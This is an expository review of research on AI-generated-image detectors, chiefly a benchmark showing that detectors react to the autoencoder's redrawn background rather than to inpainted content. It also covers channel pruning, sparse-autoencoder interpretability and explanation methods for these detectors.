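Most tests of generated-image detectors use pictures that are either entirely photographed or entirely generated, so any difference between the two groups can explain a correct answer. Inpainting allows a sharper test because it generates only part of a picture. A user marks a region of a photograph and a generator fills it in, for example by replacing a feeder beside a real hummingbird with a flower. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found that most detectors respond mainly to a faint change in the rest of the picture, including the hummingbird, rather than to the generated flower.

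### How inpainting changes the background

Most inpainting tools work on a compressed version of the photograph. An encoder reduces the picture $x$ to a small grid of numbers, called the code. A diffusion model rewrites the part of the code for the marked region, and a decoder turns the whole code back into pixels, so it redraws the hummingbird as well as the flower. In the inpainted pictures that Nebioglu and colleagues examined, 43% of the total pixel change lay outside the marked region.

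Redrawing weakens fine random noise, such as the noise from a camera's sensor. The code is too small to record the noise, so the decoder has to guess. Suppose a pixel on the bird's wing is equally likely to be 95 or 105, and the code does not tell which. If the decoder outputs 105, its squared error is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, or 50 on average. If it outputs 100, the squared error is always 25. The best guess is the average, which contains no noise. In general, if $z$ is the code, the output with the lowest squared error is $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$, and

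$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)\big].$$

The left side is the variation among photographs. The first term on the right is the variation the redrawn pictures keep, and the second is the variation they lose, including the noise.

This argument assumes that the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) is trained only to minimise squared error. In practice, its training also rewards realistic texture, so the decoder may add fine detail. The frequency spectra of inpainted pictures show a grid of bright spots, which the formula does not predict. The decoder's trace therefore seems to combine the missing noise that the formula explains with an added pattern.

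### One edit on two backgrounds

Nebioglu and colleagues made two edited versions of each photograph to separate the effect of the edit from that of the redrawn background. One was the ordinary output of the inpainting tool, and the other was that output with the original pixels restored outside the marked region. Both versions contain the same generated flower, so a detector that responds to the flower should flag both. They call this comparison Inpainting Exchange. TGIF, an earlier dataset described in *Dense Feature Interaction Network for Image Inpainting Localization* (2024), also contains generated regions put back into the original photographs. Inpainting Exchange adds the matched comparison with the ordinary output.

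The benchmark has 30,000 photographs, each with two edited versions. The photographs come from four datasets and show street scenes (12,041), interiors (7,944), everyday subjects (7,112) and celebrities' faces (2,903). The inpainting tools were Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2. About half of the edits cover at most 5% of the picture.

The researchers tested 16 detectors, including the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine, which they ran on 1,000 images each. The table gives results for seven of the 16 detectors, in per cent. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

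| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary output | Accuracy, background restored | Edits caught, ordinary output | Edits caught, background restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 97.6 | 58.4 | 97.9 | 19.5 |
| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 | 97.5 | 64.9 |
| Corvi | 94.2 | 55.4 | 89.0 | 11.4 |
| Sightengine | 92.6 | 55.5 | 86.2 | 12.0 |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4 | 54.8 | 83.4 | 10.2 |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6 | 56.2 | 66.0 | 38.1 |
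| UnivFD | 55.2 | 55.0 | 15.9 | 15.4 |

With the background restored, every detector except B-Free had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62, so a different decision threshold would not have made them reliable. UnivFD's accuracy hardly changed because it was already missing most of the edits.

B-Free did better, but mainly on large edits. On edits covering up to 20% of the picture, which make up 76% of the benchmark, it caught 56% of the edited pictures, and it flagged only 2% to 3% of the untouched photographs. A detector that guessed with so few false alarms would catch only 2% to 3% of the edits. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 56% as close to chance, which is too harsh because the figure is B-Free's detection rate, not its accuracy. B-Free depends heavily on the redrawn background, since it caught 96.3% of the same small edits with that background in place, but it also uses evidence elsewhere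 in many pictures.

People seem to use the redrawn background too. In a test, 153 participants judged 63.8% of the ordinary outputs to be edited, compared with 56.2% of the pictures with restored backgrounds and 28.4% of the untouched photographs. The difference between the two edited versions was 15.5 percentage points for faces and 0.6 for interiors, probably because people notice small distortions in a face.

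### What raises the score

Restoring the background also creates an edge between original and generated pixels, and mixing the two might affect a detector's output for reasons unrelated to the decoder's trace. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore varied the generated content, the redrawn background and the edge separately. The table shows how often the Corvi detector labelled each kind of picture as generated.

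| Picture | Generated content | Redrawn background | Edge | Labelled as generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | No | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Inpainted picture with the original region put back | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainting | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Inpainting with the background restored | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
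| Inpainting with RePaint | Yes | No | No | 10% |

Corvi labelled 91% of the photographs as generated after they had passed through the autoencoder, although they contained no generated content. In inpainted pictures, restoring the original background lowered the rate by 78 points, while removing the generated content lowered it by one. The edge between the inpainted region and the background cannot explain this difference, because Corvi flagged pictures with such an edge at both high and low rates. RePaint, which works directly on pixels and leaves the background unchanged, gave almost the same result as restoring the background.

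Results on the same test varied more among other detectors. DDA labelled 94% of the autoencoded photographs as generated, C2P-CLIP 68% and SPAI 61%. But judging by their precision and recall, C2P-CLIP also flagged about 27% of untouched photographs and SPAI about 42%, so the autoencoder added about 41 points for C2P-CLIP and 19 for SPAI. The background had at least 36 times as much effect as the generated content for Corvi, DDA and the two commercial services, and about twice as much for B-Free and SPAI.

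Part of this imbalance may come from the size of the edits. Corvi is a ResNet-50, which averages each activation map over the whole picture. If one map has the value 1.0 wherever the decoder's trace is present and 0 elsewhere, its average is 1.0 for an ordinary inpainted picture, but only 0.04 when the trace is confined to an edit covering 4% of the picture, the median size in the benchmark. The detector could then respond to the flower as strongly as to any other redrawn region and still label the picture as real. This is an inference from the network's design, but another result supports it. When the researchers gave Corvi only the edited region, its accuracy was about 75% for both versions.

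Training experiments also suggest that the edited regions contain usable evidence, though less than the background does. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary inpainted pictures was right on 97.3% of such pictures but only 55.7% of those with restored backgrounds. When trained on pictures with restored backgrounds, it was right on 71.2% of those and 74.5% of ordinary inpainted ones. Further training on ordinary inpainting lowered B-Free's accuracy on restored backgrounds from 81.1% to 62.8%, so it seems to have come to rely on the easier background cue instead of other evidence. Further training on restored backgrounds instead raised that accuracy to 84.7%, but it rose only to 61.2% on pictures edited with FLUX.1, an inpainting tool absent from the training data.

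### Whether the decoder's trace is spurious

The answer depends on what "generated" means. It can mean that a generator's decoder produced the pixels, or that a generator invented what the picture shows. These usually go together in a fully generated picture, but they come apart in the paired edits:

| Picture | Pixels from a generator's decoder | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | Everywhere | None |
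| Ordinary inpainting | Everywhere | The flower |
| Inpainting with the background restored | In the flower | The flower |
| Inpainting with RePaint | None, as it has no such decoder | The flower |

If the label refers to how the pixels were made, the decoder's trace is a core feature, unlike a difference in JPEG compression, which depends only on how someone stored the files. Rajan and Lee use the label in this sense. DDA and B-Free train on reconstructed photographs labelled as generated, so when DDA flagged 94% of the autoencoded photographs, its answers matched how such images were labelled in training. Nebioglu and colleagues count the same answers as errors.

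If the label refers to invented content, the trace is spurious, and it is also harmful in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense because it triggers the label by itself. The autoencoded photograph corresponds to a picture of a feeder with no hummingbird, and the flower on a restored background corresponds to a hummingbird with no feeder.

Someone checking a news photograph is looking for invented content. Corvi is likely to flag the whole picture if a photographer uses ordinary inpainting to remove a speck of dust, but it will probably miss an added person if the software restores the background. Some widely used editing programs can do this automatically, so Corvi can miss an edit even when nobody meant to mislead a detector. The trace is more useful for keeping a generator's output out of a collection of photographs, where even a faithful reconstruction may be unwanted.

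Even for that purpose, the trace depends on the generator. Corvi's accuracy on ordinary inpainting was 95.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 88.2% for FLUX.1, whose autoencoder changes the background less, and 54.8% for RePaint. A detector that relies on traces from one family of decoders may therefore miss images from generators with a different design, whichever meaning of the label one chooses.

### Removing channels that respond to one side of an edit

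An edit with a known boundary can also help examine a detector's internal features. In *Dissect and Prune* (ICML 2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues introduced DEAR, a method that uses such edits to decide which features to remove. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 fill a random rectangle in each photograph, kept the original background and softened the edge. Because they chose the rectangle, they knew which pixels were generated without anyone having to outline them.

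The detectors they studied, Corvi and Rajan, have 2,048 final activation maps, or channels. For each channel $k$, DEAR computes

$$S_k = \mu^{\text{in}}_k - \mu^{\text{bg}}_k,$$

where $\mu^{\text{in}}_k$ is the channel's mean activation inside the rectangle and $\mu^{\text{bg}}_k$ is its mean outside. Averaged over about 6,400 pictures, a high score means that the channel responds mostly to generated regions, and a low negative score means that it responds mostly to photographed ones. DEAR removes the channels at both extremes and retrains the final layer on the original training data plus the edited pictures.

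Channels that respond to photographed regions may represent compression traces, which is a clear reason to remove them. Kim and colleagues also removed the channels that respond most strongly to generated regions, because the channels at both extremes changed most when they compressed the pictures with WebP. They interpret the channels that respond most strongly to generated regions as fragile shortcuts tied to particular generators.

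The link between extreme scores and fragility may partly reflect differences in activation size. Suppose two channels behave identically, except that one has activations ten times larger. Its score $S_k$ is ten times larger, and its squared change under compression, which Kim and colleagues used to measure fragility, is a hundred times larger. It would look more extreme and more fragile even though it carries the same information. Dividing each channel's activations by their typical size before the comparison would remove this effect.

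Fragile evidence is not necessarily spurious. Compression can erase the fine traces in a generated image of a flower, but those traces are genuine evidence when they are present. DEAR's scores help to choose features that survive processing, but they do not show which features are part of what "generated" means.

The table shows DEAR's results on pictures from nine generators after random compression, resizing and colour changes. The figures are averages in per cent. Stay-Positive is Rajan and Lee's method, which ignores evidence for the real class.

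| Detector | AUROC | Photographs recognised | Generated pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 79.2 | 97.3 | 47.7 |
| Corvi with Stay-Positive | 89.5 | 96.8 | 51.0 |
| Corvi with DEAR | 92.3 | 76.5 | 90.2 |
| Rajan | 92.9 | 99.9 | 58.2 |
| Rajan with Stay-Positive | 90.6 | 99.1 | 62.3 |
| Rajan with DEAR | 97.1 | 95.1 | 89.5 |

For Corvi, DEAR caught far more generated pictures but also flagged nearly a quarter of the photographs. Much of its advantage over Stay-Positive comes from labelling more images as generated overall, since the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose by only 2.8 points. The result for Rajan is better, since the AUROC improved more and the detector still recognised 95.1% of photographs. The edited pictures also gave the final layer new training data, so these figures combine the effects of pruning and extra data.

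Kim and colleagues argue that DEAR removed false evidence for the real class rather than trading one kind of error for another. At WebP quality 90, Corvi's detection of generated pictures rose from 33.8% to 71.5%, and they point out that the original detector already recognised nearly all photographs under WebP. But the comparison doesn't report how many photographs the pruned detector recognises, which is needed to rule out a trade-off. Retraining the final layer also doesn't show what the original detector used. One could test that by switching off the same channels without retraining and recording how the original detector's outputs change.

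### Sparse autoencoders and simulated defects

DEAR records where a channel responds but not what it responds to. In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) tried to identify the defects that a face-forgery detector relies on. Their detector used the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model, and they trained sparse autoencoders on the encoder's activations for 250 real and 250 fake faces. They then edited ten faces to simulate four defects, each at eight strengths: warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, a blurred edge around the face and mismatched colour.

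The researchers measured how strongly each sparse autoencoder unit's activation correlated with the strength of a defect. Only a few hundred of the 16,384 units had an absolute correlation above 0.5, and more than 80% stayed below 0.2. Some units seemed to respond specifically to warping or blur. Such units also became active when the researchers added defects to real photographs, so they respond to the defect itself rather than to a more general sign of forgery.

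This is evidence that the network encodes blur and warping, but not that the detector relies on them. The simulated defects may not resemble those in the fake faces. Sahoo and Junkin also do not report how often adding a defect to a photograph changed the detector's answer, which would have been a direct test of reliance.

They did test reliance another way, by pushing the activations along directions built from selected units. Accuracy rose when they pushed one way, peaking at a strength of about 1.5, and fell when they pushed the opposite way. The selected directions therefore affect the output, but the experiment does not separate blur from warping or lighting, and it does not compare the selected directions with random ones.

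The missing comparison matters because Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders with either their directions or their activation patterns fixed at random values can perform almost as well as fully trained ones. The trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and 0.72 in a test of editing a model's behaviour through the units, while the partly random versions scored 0.87 and 0.73. These experiments did not involve forgery detectors, but they show that a plausible name and a successful edit do not establish that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

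*DNA* (2026) argues that networks trained on ordinary images already contain a sparse set of neurons sensitive to traces left by image generators. If so, a detector built on such a network would not have to learn these traces from scratch, though it might still not use them.

### Explanations in words

Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, looked in CLIP-based detectors for cues that people can name. They paired photographs with pictures generated from descriptions of them, and used CLIP to score every picture on 168 written cues about its appearance. Among pictures of the same class, cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished ones tended to get higher "generated" scores than messier ones.

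A polished appearance is a spurious cue under both meanings of "generated", because professional photographs can have it too. It would also be unreliable across generators. CLIP-based detectors reached a mean average precision of 0.92 on the new paired dataset, but only 0.42 when the researchers tested transfer to an older benchmark whose generated pictures came mostly from another family of generators. Guessing would score about 0.5. If the older generated pictures looked less polished than the photographs, a detector that relied on polish would be expected to score below that, though other differences could also explain the result.

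Willi and colleagues report associations, and the cues overlap, so a correlation with "polished" may be due to lighting or sharpness. The pattern of cues also varied strongly with the training data. When they split a detector's decision into eight directions, hoping to name each one, the directions changed with training's random starting values. They therefore based their analysis on the single overall direction, which was more stable.

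*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) describes FOX, a system that writes a full explanation for each picture. The researchers first train a detector and then freeze its weights, so that learning to write explanations cannot make it less accurate. Another network learns to turn the detector's features into vectors that resemble those of written explanations, and these vectors guide a small vision-language model as it writes. The detector reached a mean AUROC of 97.4% on 14 generators that were absent from its training data.

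The explanations scored 69.8 on one dataset and 56.1 on another by BERTScore, which measures how closely an explanation matches a reference text about the picture in meaning. A high score does not mean that the detector used the defect the explanation names. Giakoumoglou and colleagues say that the vectors do not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. The language model also receives the detector's answer in its prompt, so it may produce convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

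Paired edits could test such explanations. Suppose FOX labels the picture of the hummingbird "generated", and its explanation is that the flower's petals are malformed. If restoring the original background changes the label to "real", the petals were not enough to produce the first label, since they have not changed. If replacing the flower with the original feeder does not change the label, the petals were not necessary for it either.
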